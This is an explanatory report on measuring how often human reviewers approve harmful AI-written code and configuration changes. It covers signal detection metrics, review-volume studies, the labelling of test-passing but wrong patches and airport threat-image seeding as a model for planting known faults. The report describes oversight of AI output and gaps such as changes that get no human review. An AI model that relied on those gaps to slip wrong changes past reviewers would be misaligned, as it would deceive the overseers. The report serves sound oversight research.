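# Measuring how often human reviewers wrongly approve AI-written changes under high volume

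## What a false-accept rate is, and why an approval rate cannot replace it

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it goes into use. The author submits the change as a pull request, a set of changes waiting for approval, and automated tests run on it. A reviewer then approves it, rejects it or asks for revisions. After approval the author can merge it, which means adding it to the main copy of the code. Changes to configuration, the settings that determine how a running system behaves (such as who may log in or how much memory a server may take), often go through the same steps.

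AI agents write more and more of these changes. An agent is a program built on a language model that takes a task, edits files and runs commands largely on its own. The reviewer may be the first person to read such a change, and is often the last check before it reaches users. The change has already passed its tests, so the tests missed any harm that remains. The false-accept rate is the share of these harmful changes that a reviewer approves.

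An organisation can compute an approval rate from its logs in minutes. It cannot compute a false-accept rate the same way, because the logs record reviewers' decisions but not whether each change should have been approved. The approval rate is not a substitute, because a rise or fall in it does not show whether reviewers have become less or more careful (see the arithmetic below).

### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

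A change is either harmful or harmless, and the reviewer either approves or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. A request for revisions counts as a rejection here, since the change does not go in as it stands.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful change | False accept (a miss) | Hit |
| Harmless change | Correct approval | False reject (a false alarm) |

A false accept that goes into use is called an escape. Each rate is a count divided by a total, and most confusion about the rates comes from dividing by the wrong total.

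| Rate | Count | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| False-accept rate | Harmful changes approved | All harmful changes reviewed |
| False-reject rate | Harmless changes rejected | All harmless changes reviewed |
| Approval rate | Changes approved, harmful or not | All changes reviewed |
| Prevalence | Harmful changes | All changes reaching the reviewer |

Other fields call the false-accept rate the miss rate, and they call the false-reject rate the false-alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of harmful items that the reviewer rejects, so it equals one minus the false-accept rate.

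### Two reviewers who both approve 97%

Suppose 1,000 changes have passed their tests and 10 of them are harmful, a prevalence of 1%. Two reviewers, Ines and Tom, each review all 1,000 and reject 30. Ines's rejections include 4 of the harmful changes, and Tom's include 9.

| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes rejected | 4 | 9 |
| Harmful changes approved | 6 | 1 |
| Harmless changes rejected | 26 | 21 |
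| Harmless changes approved | 964 | 969 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| False-accept rate | 60% | 10% |
| False-reject rate | 2.6% | 2.1% |

Ines approves six times as many harmful changes as Tom, though both have an approval rate of 97%. That rate is realistic, since people have approved about 97% of AI agents' requests for permission to run commands.

The reason is plain once the approval rate is written in terms of the others. With prevalence *p*,

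approval rate = (1 − *p*) × (1 − false-reject rate) + *p* × false-accept rate.

At a prevalence of 1%, the false-accept rate has a weight of 0.01 in the approval rate. If a reviewer went from catching every bad change to catching none, the false-accept rate would rise from 0% to 100%, but the approval rate would rise by only one percentage point. A one-point change in the false-reject rate moves the approval rate by almost as much. In practice, the approval rate therefore mostly measures how readily a reviewer approves harmless changes.

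An approval rate sets a minimum false-accept rate above 0% only when the reviewer rejects fewer changes than there are harmful ones, and calculating that minimum requires knowing how many are harmful. If 10 of the 1,000 changes are harmful and a reviewer rejects only 5 changes, at least 5 harmful ones were approved, so the false-accept rate is at least 50%. With 30 rejections, the false-accept rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A reviewer who picked those 30 at random would approve 97% of the harmful changes on average.

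For the same reason, two other measures cannot replace the false-accept rate. One is the share of approved changes that turn out fine, which is 99.4% for Ines, 99.9% for Tom, and 99.0% for someone who approves everything unread. The other is the share of all decisions that were right, which is 96.8% for Ines and 97.8% for Tom, but higher, at 99%, for the person who approves everything unread.

### Sensitivity and criterion

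A low false-accept rate is not enough to show that a reviewer is good. Someone who rejects every change has a false-accept rate of 0% but a false-reject rate of 100%, which makes the review useless. Similarly, Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, point out that a candidate in an airport security screening test could get a high hit rate simply by judging most bags dangerous. At a real checkpoint, this would cause long queues.

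Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions made under uncertainty, separates two things that a hit rate combines, the reviewer's sensitivity and criterion. It treats each change as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful changes give more evidence on average than harmless ones, but the amount varies within each group, forming two bell curves that overlap. The reviewer rejects any change with evidence above a cut-off. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell harmful changes from harmless ones, measured by the distance between the curves. The criterion is the position of the cut-off, or how much evidence the reviewer wants before rejecting a change.

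Both can be worked out from two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in those units. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer is guessing, and rejects harmful and harmless items equally often. The criterion, c, is 0 when the cut-off lies midway between the two centres, positive when the reviewer is reluctant to reject, and negative when the reviewer is quick to reject.

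Ines has a hit rate of 0.40 and a false-alarm rate of 0.026. The z values are −0.25 and −1.94, which gives d′ = 1.69 and c = 1.10. Tom's rates are 0.90 and 0.021, with z values of 1.28 and −2.03, so his d′ is 3.31 and his c is 0.37. He is much better at telling bad changes from good ones, and he also needs less evidence to reject a change.

Suppose a manager tells Ines to be stricter, and she gets her false-accept rate down to Tom's 10% without becoming any better at spotting harm, so her d′ stays at 1.69. To catch 9 in 10 harmful changes, she must lower her criterion until her false-alarm rate reaches 34%, and she rejects about 340 of the 990 harmless changes instead of 26. Her approval rate falls to 65%. Hofer and Schwaninger describe a real shift of this kind among airport screeners. The day after the September 11, 2001 attacks, many screeners began to treat a bag as dangerous at the smallest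 uncertainty. Their hit rate and false alarms both rose, while their ability to detect threats stayed about the same.

A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z value, so d′ cannot be calculated for the reviewer who rejects everything, or for one who catches 10 harmful changes out of 10. A common correction is to add 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11.

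A more serious problem is that d′ assumes two normal curves of equal width. Hofer and Schwaninger checked this on 62 people who judged X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb, before and after training. Participants also rated their confidence, which let the researchers plot hits against false alarms at many cut-offs. Two straight lines seemed to fit the plots better than the smooth curve the theory predicts, and the departure from that curve looked larger after training.

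The researchers therefore recommended reporting a second measure, A′, alongside d′. It needs no assumption about the shape of the curves, and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, and H at least as large as F,

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)].

Ines's A′ is 0.83 and Tom's is 0.97, the same order as before. But A′ still depends partly on the criterion. If Ines were stricter and her d′ stayed the same, her A′ would be 0.87. We also have no reason to expect code review to fit the normal curves better than bomb detection does. It is safer to publish the false-accept and false-reject rates themselves and to treat d′ and A′ as summaries of them.

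### More changes, and longer reviews

The number of escapes is the number of changes reviewed, times the prevalence, times the false-accept rate. A reviewer whose false-accept rate stays the same will therefore let more harm through as the number of changes grows. That number has grown quickly. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a GitHub figure that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* reports, from a company post, that changes going into the main code repository at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, notes that changes per developer per month at Meta rose by 51% in a year.

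The broadest evidence on what this does to review comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a paper by two Harvard economists. It uses records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, the economists could compare the change at firms that had just adopted them with the change over the same months at firms that had not. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the results of their November 2026 update, which covers 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

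| After a firm adopted AI agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |

In an earlier version of the study, which had somewhat smaller estimates, the average review went from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. In the November figures, firms also put an estimated 43.4% more labour into review and 22.7% less into coding. The number of tasks that teams marked as resolved rose by 13.7%, far less than the amount of code, and Chen and Stratton call that estimate borderline. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) likewise found that only part of AI's large gains on individual tasks had carried through to software that was released and used. They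 too attribute this to human bottlenecks. In four major app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no rise in total usage.

Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that review under this pressure becomes a rubber stamp at most teams. He withdrew the claim after reading the study, because reviewers were taking longer and commenting more while bug reports per developer showed no significant change. He now thinks that review is "holding the line". He may be right, but the figures do not establish it. If bug reports tracked escapes and the number of developers held steady, a flat count of bug reports alongside 35.7% more pull requests would mean that prevalence times false-accept rate had fallen by about a quarter. The false-accept rate could have fallen because reviewers caught a larger share of the harmful changes. Prevalence could also have fallen, because better tests and AI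 review tools, which 79.1% of the firms had adopted, may have removed more of those changes before a person looked. Chen and Stratton's model supports Woodruff's reading, because it assumes that AI lowers the quality of the code that reviewers receive. But bug reports are a poor proxy for escapes, and the study has no data on incidents, as Woodruff notes. He also suspects that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

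*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per line of changed code fell in open-source AI projects on GitHub. By June 2026 the rate had dropped to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Chen and Stratton found that comments per pull request rose at the firms they studied, and the difference in units does not explain the conflict. Their averages imply only about 6% more lines per pull request, so comments per line at those firms must also have risen, by about 30%. A more likely explanation is that commercial firms with paid reviewers responded differently from open-source projects.

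Some changes now get no human review. At one company that had told its engineers to double their output, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded human involvement in 84% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, though maintainers may have read some of them without leaving a trace. Anthropic's Claude Code team deliberately lets some changes skip human approval. A classifier sorts changes by risk, and those in the lowest tier need only pass the automated checks.

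A reviewer's false-accept rate should exclude changes that nobody reviewed, but those changes matter a great deal to the organisation. Suppose that Tom, whose false-accept rate is 10%, reviews 68% of changes, the other 32% go in without review, and harmful changes are equally common in both groups. The organisation then lets through 32% plus a tenth of 68%, or about 39% of all harmful changes. Anyone who publishes a false-accept rate should also report the share of changes reviewed.

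Reviewers' own accounts suggest that they are under strain even where review continues. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Among those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. While 47% said they more often gave a less thorough review than they wanted, 19% said they did so less often. Subtly incorrect code had become more common according to 40% and less common according to 26%, which hints that prevalence may be rising with volume.

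These are opinions, and developers cannot report a harmful change if they approved it and never heard of it again. In an interview for the same study, though, one developer described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would also have broken how nearly everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after merging it.

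## Deciding which test-passing changes count as harmful

People have to decide which changes were harmful before they can calculate a false-accept rate, because every change in question has already passed the automated tests. How they define "harmful" can halve the resulting rate.

### Faults that pass the tests

An automated test runs code on inputs a developer chose and compares the result with the one the developer expected. A silent defect is a fault in code that passes every such test. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The task was to send a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The official fix converts the password to text first, but 25 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) omit that step.

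```python
env["PGPASSWORD"] = passwd        # AI-written patch
env["PGPASSWORD"] = str(passwd)   # official fix
```

The original test tries only the password `secret`, which is already text, so both versions pass. If a site's settings store the password as a number, such as 12345, the AI-written version stops with an error.

Yu and colleagues examined 100 AI-written patches that had passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. In 47 the logic was wrong, and 35 fixed the main case but missed others. A patch can also solve the wrong problem because the AI misread the request, and tests written by an AI may repeat the misreading. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on two models' patches, all of which had passed AI-written tests. The benchmark's own hidden tests then rejected 22% of one model's patches and 33% of the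 other's. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers in which respondents named similar faults as the hardest to diagnose: misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases.

Security flaws often pass tests because most tests check ordinary use rather than attacks. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had four Claude models write Python for 26 tasks that invite common vulnerabilities. Static analysers, which scan code without running it, gave no warnings for 31% of the weakest model's programs and 54% of the strongest's. The tasks were unusually risky, and a warning is not a confirmed vulnerability. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers had merged some AI-written changes that added security warnings, with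 no visible discussion of security.

### Faults that only domain knowledge reveals

Some code breaks a rule that the code itself doesn't state. Zietsman (2026) studied this in three small experiments, each with five short Python functions that had one planted bug apiece. AI models reviewed each function five times without a description of the rules it had to follow. For comparison, Zietsman ran executable specifications, which state the required result for a given situation in a form a computer can check.

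Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that ends a step too early, every time. In the second experiment, the bugs broke the conventions of a particular field. Claude always found three of them, which had clues in the code, such as a year fixed at 365 days. It never found the bug in a function that estimated interest rates along a straight line, where bond markets use a logarithmic method. In all five reviews of that function, it raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the code correct.

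In the third experiment, four models caught the bug in 57 of 100 reviews. None of them ever noticed a breach of the medical coding rule that the external cause of an injury cannot be the principal diagnosis. Another function swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Three models missed the swap in every run, and Claude stated the swapped figures as the real rule.

The specifications caught all 15 bugs, but they targeted those exact bugs, so this does not show how well ordinary specifications would do. The reviewers were also AI models, not people. In the second experiment, the code at first mistakenly included comments stating the convention, so the AI reviewer could simply compare the code with the comments. Zietsman had to remove them to test the model without that help. A human reviewer who has never heard of the convention is probably in much the same position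 as the model without the comments. Whoever labels the changes therefore needs the rule in writing or a colleague who knows the field. It also helps to record whether the reviewer had access to the rule, because more time per review will not help someone who could not have known it.

### A valid configuration file that crashed 8.5 million computers

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* report. The crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines, among others. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the failure.

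CrowdStrike's software watches a computer for signs of attack. The company sends out new detection patterns as configuration files to avoid changing the program each time. In February 2024 it added a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. This did no harm while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything. The July file was the first to put something other than a wildcard there. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

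| Check | Why it did not catch the fault |
|---|---|
| Building the program | No step compared the 21 fields in the definition with the 20 values in the code |
| Automated tests of the new pattern type | All 12 test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test | The test pattern matched any value |
| Earlier files sent to customers | They used a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Validation of the July file | The validator relied on the definition, which listed 21 fields |

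CrowdStrike has since started testing every new pattern before release and releasing patterns in stages. CrowdStrike's engineers develop these patterns, so this was not a failure of AI, but a reviewer of AI-written configuration can face the same problem. Someone who read only the July file would have seen a valid pattern in a field that the definition allowed, because the file was harmful only in combination with older code. Labellers should therefore judge a change by what it would do in the system it will enter, even if part of the fault lies elsewhere.

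### How many test-passing changes are wrong

The best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an AI agent the code of an open-source project and a real problem report from it. Hidden tests then check the agent's patch. Many of these patches are public, so researchers can recheck them, and most who do have used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people screened for fairness.

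Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests by first using a language model to write tests for code that the original ones had skipped. They then had the model write deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject those. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that the same tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 patches from 39 agents.

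Some of these patches may be correct, because the stronger tests derive from the official fix and may require behavior that the problem report didn't specify. One could object, for instance, that nobody told the agents to handle numeric passwords. Yu and colleagues found tests that were too closely tied to the official fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected them. Shen and colleagues then checked 90 Django patches against written rules, 60 that had failed the stronger tests and 30 that had passed. They judged 8 of the 60 to be correct and 3 of the 30 to be wrong.

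The second kind of error matters more than it seems to, because far more patches pass the stronger tests than fail them. The stronger tests rejected 16.7% of all passing Django patches. If the error rates in the sample held for the rest, the true share of wrong patches would be about 23%. Shen and colleagues also had an AI model judge whether the problem report required the behaviour that each wrong patch lacked. For 32 of the 55 patches finally labelled wrong, the report may not have required it. Counting only the other 23 as wrong lowers the share to about 6%. These adjustments are rough because they rest on 90 patches, chosen one per problem report, and the reports were not typical of all Django tasks.

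An earlier study, PatchDiff, shows how much the share of patches counted as wrong depends on the unclear cases (counts from Wu and colleagues). It ran all of the developers' own tests, including those that the benchmark leaves out, and found that 68 of 877 passing patches were wrong. A separate comparison flagged 260 that behaved differently from the official fix on some input. The PatchDiff researchers inspected 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. If those 77 were typical of the 260, and if all the patches that neither check flagged were right, 11% of the 877 were wrong when uncertain patches count as correct, and 31% when they count as incorrect.

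The research organisation METR instead asked whether a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, would accept the patches. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches for 95 problem reports. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. To check how consistent the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and did not tell the maintainers who had written which patches. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

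METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers as judges than with tests. The gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the test-passing patches. Maintainers saw several patches for the same problem, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

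The adjustment is sensible but imprecise. It rests on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The agents also couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. The news site The Decoder points out that many rejections were for functional errors, but others were for poor code quality, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of the agents' patches were harmful.

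| Standard that the patch fails | Share of test-passing patches |
|---|---|
| The problem report clearly requires the missing behaviour (rough estimate from Shen and colleagues' Django sample) | 6% |
| All of the developers' own tests (PatchDiff) | 8% |
| Developers' tests, plus inspected differences from the official fix (PatchDiff) | 11–31% |
| Strengthened tests (Yu and colleagues) | 20% |
| Strengthened tests with labels corrected (rough estimate from the same Django sample) | 23% |
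| A maintainer would merge it (METR) | About 50% |

A fair working estimate is that one in five test-passing patches on this benchmark was wrong, with a plausible range of about 6% to 30%. None of these studies rated how much damage the patches would have done, so the dangerous share is unknown, though presumably much smaller.

The patches are also old, since all of them come from agents available by the end of 2025. By September 2026 the best model passed 97% of SWE-bench Verified, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. That score does not show that a smaller share of its passing patches is wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. On a newer benchmark that also assesses whether a solution is "tasteful", Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that the three best models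 each met this standard on 34.7% of tasks, though the remainder includes tasks that they failed outright. An organisation cannot take its own prevalence of harmful changes from any of these figures, so it has to label a sample of its own changes.

### How to label a change

Maintainers' past decisions to merge or reject changes are unreliable labels for harm. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-tested 30 merged AI-written changes meant to improve performance, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Maintainers also reject changes for reasons other than harm. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that they closed some requests because they broke a project's AI policy or just looked AI-generated, and closed most without any comment.

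A scale with four levels is enough for most purposes.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Could cause an outage, a security breach, lost data or injury | The CrowdStrike file; the swapped fuel reserves |
| Wrong | Fails a requirement or breaks something that worked, but the damage is limited and easy to undo | The error with numeric passwords |
| Unmergeable | Works, but the team would want it revised | Duplicated code |
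| Acceptable | Could go in as it stands | |

Changes in the top two levels count as harmful. The team should write down the rules for each level, with examples from its own systems, before anyone labels a change. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which project maintainers also define "mergeable" first. The company reports 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified.

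Two people should then separately label every change in the sample. Neither should be the original reviewer, and neither should know what that reviewer decided or whether an AI wrote the change. Shen and colleagues warn against rechecking only the cases where the reviewer and the label disagree, because corrections can then only make the reviewer look better.

A label of "wrong" or "dangerous" needs evidence. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) counts a patch as incorrect only if there is a counterexample, a script that shows the failure when someone runs it. Another 172 patches stayed undetermined because they had no working counterexample, even though two AI labellers both called them incorrect. This rule works well for crashes and wrong results. For a security flaw or a configuration value, triggering the failure may take too much work or be too dangerous, so the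 labeller should instead describe the exact situation that leads to harm and cite the rule or document that the change breaks.

### Agreement and disputed cases

Even professionals often disagree about whether a patch is correct. In a study described by Wu and colleagues, 35 developers judged 189 patches, with five judgments on each, and were unanimous on only 118. Anyone measuring wrong approvals should therefore report how well the labellers agreed.

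Simple percentage agreement is misleading when harm is rare. Suppose two people label 200 changes, and each calls 10 of them harmful, but only 6 are the same ones. They agree on 192 changes, or 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each picked 5% of changes at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.05² + 0.95²), so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.58. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share labelled harmful. Here that is 9.5%, and AC1 is 0.96. On the same data, kappa suggests moderate agreement and AC1 suggests near-perfect agreement, so it is best to publish the counts themselves. Here, 14 changes were called harmful by at least one person but only 6 by both, which is a sign that the rules need work.

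When the two labellers disagree, a third person who knows the system should look at their evidence and decide. Wu and colleagues list several causes of disputes, including a vague problem report, an invalid test input and an incidental detail of the official fix. Recording the cause helps because a vague rule can be rewritten. If the evidence is still inconclusive, the label should remain "uncertain", and the false-accept rate should be calculated twice, first treating uncertain changes as harmless and then as harmful. For example, if a reviewer approved 10 of 40 harmful changes and 8 of 10 uncertain ones, the rate would be 25% in the first calculation and 36% in the second.

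Labelling errors distort the false-accept rate even when nobody disputes the labels. In Shen and colleagues' sample, 8 of the 60 patches first labelled incorrect were actually correct. A perfect reviewer would have approved those 8 and so received a false-accept rate of 13%.

### Counting unmergeable changes as harmful

Suppose 1,000 test-passing changes consist of 10 dangerous, 90 wrong, 200 unmergeable and 700 acceptable ones. Two reviewers, Priya and Marek, each approve 6 of the dangerous changes and 45 of the wrong ones, and each reject 14 of the acceptable ones. They differ only on the unmergeable changes. Priya cares about tidy code and approves 40 of them, while Marek approves 160.

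| Changes counted as harmful | Priya's false-accept rate | Marek's false-accept rate | Priya's false-reject rate | Marek's false-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous only | 60% | 60% | 22% | 10% |
| Dangerous or wrong | 51% | 51% | 19% | 6% |
| Unmergeable or worse | 30% | 70% | 2% | 2% |

Priya and Marek are equally good at stopping dangerous changes. If unmergeable changes also count as harmful, Priya's false-accept rate is half what it is for dangerous changes alone, and Marek appears to be more than twice as bad as she is. Counting unmergeable changes as harmless raises Priya's false-reject rate to around 20%, though most of the changes she rejected did need more work.

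It is better to report separate false-accept rates for dangerous changes and wrong changes, and to calculate the false-reject rate from acceptable changes only. The wider definition supplies 300 cases instead of 10, which is too few for a precise rate, but judgments of the extra cases are mostly a matter of taste, which varies from person to person. For example, METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once merged. Teams that want to track code quality can report approvals of unmergeable changes on a separate line.

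## Measuring by planting known threats: the airport method

Labelling real changes is slow and yields few harmful ones when harm is rare. If 1% of changes are harmful, two people have to label 1,000 changes to find about 10 that can be used to judge a reviewer. Airports have a more extreme version of this problem, since hardly any passengers carry bombs, and many airports get around it by planting threats. A planted threat, or seeded item, needs no labelling because whoever planted it already knows it is harmful.

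At an airport checkpoint, officers called screeners look at X-ray images of passengers' bags and decide which bags to stop. Threat image projection is software that inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and other prohibited items into the images of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, planned an early trial for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress had told to improve screeners' performance. They predicted that without planted threats, screeners would become worse at telling threats from harmless objects and more reluctant to stop a bag. A screener almost never sees a real bomb, so nearly every alarm is false, and false alarms tend to cause trouble for the person who raises them. Cormier and Fobes hoped that planted threats would counter both tendencies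 and show supervisors which screeners could do the job.

### How threat image projection works

The fullest account of the method comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They studied a European airport where screeners moved about every 20 minutes between four checkpoint positions, including reading X-ray images.

1. The airport compiles a library of images. This one had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, one for each type of X-ray machine. At least 600 images in each library showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other items. Every object appeared from four angles, so a library held about 250 objects. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.
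2. While a screener works, the software picks an image at random and projects it onto a random spot in the X-ray of a real bag. Airports usually do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. Here the share was 2.9%.
3. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
4. The system immediately shows whether the bag contained a projected image. If it did, the screener examines the same bag again without the image. If it did not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A screener who fails to react within a set time gets a message about the missed image, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data Forassessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain.
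5. The system records a hit or a miss under the screener's login, and the airport works out each screener's hit rate on projected images, often over six months.
6. Screeners whose hit rate is below a minimum must retrain. At many airports under EU rules, they can return to work only after passing a test in reading X-ray images, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their hit rates.

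A missed image does no damage, because the threat exists only on the screen. That is a big advantage over planting a harmful code change, which somebody could merge.

An alternative is an exam away from the checkpoint, where everyone sees the same images and scores are easy to compare. Cormier and Fobes planned to use such exams too, but they warned that an exam contains far more threats than real work does, which can change how readily people raise an alarm. Projection keeps the real queue, bags and time pressure, but the airport loses control over which images each person gets. It also cannot be sure that a recorded decision belongs to one person, since a supervisor sometimes helps with a difficult bag.

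### How many planted items it takes to rate one person

Riz à Porta and colleagues list three reasons some projected images are much easier to spot than others: the angle of the object, the things that overlap it, and the clutter in the bag. A gun lying flat in a half-empty bag is hard to miss, but the same gun seen end-on beneath a laptop may be nearly invisible. Because the software draws images at random, one screener may get an easier set than another, and a difference in their hit rates may be due to chance.

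Reliability is the share of the variation between people that is real:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

The true variance is the spread in screeners' underlying ability, and the error variance is the spread that chance adds. A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance in hit rates comes from differences in ability and the rest from chance.

Buser and colleagues estimated reliability from 1,199,838 insertions that 728 screeners saw from July 2015 to June 2019. They used the split-half method, which treats one record as two tests. They put each screener's insertions in time order, grouped them into consecutive pairs, and randomly assigned one of each pair to the first half and the other to the second. They then calculated each screener's hit rate in both halves and correlated the two across screeners. If hit rates reflect ability, screeners who do well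 in one half should do well in the other. The researchers repeated the random split 10,000 times and averaged the correlations.

That correlation describes a record only half as long as the real one, and longer records are more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula makes the correction:

r₂ = *k*r₁ / [1 + (*k* − 1)r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the shorter record, and r₂ is the reliability of a record *k* times as long. Suppose each half has 25 insertions and the two hit rates correlate at 0.38. The full record of 50 is twice as long, so its reliability is (2 × 0.38) / (1 + 0.38), or 0.55. For 100 insertions, *k* is 4, and the reliability is 1.52 / 2.14, or 0.71.

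Solving the formula for *k* gives the length needed for a target:

*k* = r₂(1 − r₁) / [r₁(1 − r₂)]

Going from 0.7 to 0.8 takes 1.7 times as many insertions, and going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes 3.9 times as many.

The formula assumes that every insertion measures the same ability and that this ability stays constant over six months. Projection might well violate these assumptions, so Buser and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the correlations they observed for halves of 5 to 50 insertions. The two matched closely in all eight half-year periods. They then used the formula to calculate how many insertions each screener needed.

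| Period | Reliability of 0.7 | Reliability of 0.8 | Reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Eighth half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

By the usual convention in psychological testing, a reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. A decision with consequences for one person, such as compulsory retraining, needs at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Screeners at this airport saw an average of 345 insertions in six months, which is usually enough for 0.8 but not for 0.9. But in the eighth half-year, 82% of screeners saw too few for 0.8, and nobody saw the 728 needed for 0.9. Any retraining decision based on that half-year alone would have depended too much on luck.

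These numbers make it very hard to rate individual code reviewers. With 2.9% of items planted, a reviewer has to judge about 4,300 items to meet 125 planted ones. A busy screener does that in a little over two months, but a code reviewer who handles ten changes a day would need about 430 working days.

Reliability shows how well a hit rate separates strong screeners from weak ones. It does not show how far off one person's hit rate may be, for which the standard error is more useful:

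standard error = *s* × √(1 − reliability)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the measured hit rates. If *s* is 8 percentage points and the reliability is 0.7, the standard error is 4.4 points. A screener with a measured hit rate of 80% could then plausibly have a true one anywhere from 71% to 89%. An organisation that only wants a rate for its whole team can pool everyone's results, and does not need a reliable score for each person.

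### Reliability falls when the planted items get too easy

The number of insertions needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled between the first half-year and the eighth. Buser and colleagues traced this to rising hit rates. In the first five half-years, the average hit rate was below 90%, and roughly 100 insertions were enough. As the average kept rising, the measurement error shrank, but the differences between screeners shrank faster, so it took more insertions to tell the screeners apart reliably.

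Hofer and Schwaninger may have met the same problem years earlier. Their projection data were reliable for checked baggage, with values above 0.7, but reached at most 0.58 for cabin baggage, where hit rates were high. Another possible explanation they gave was that the checked-baggage system used complete images of bags already containing a threat. Staff could inspect those images beforehand and remove any that were unrealistic, too easy or too hard.

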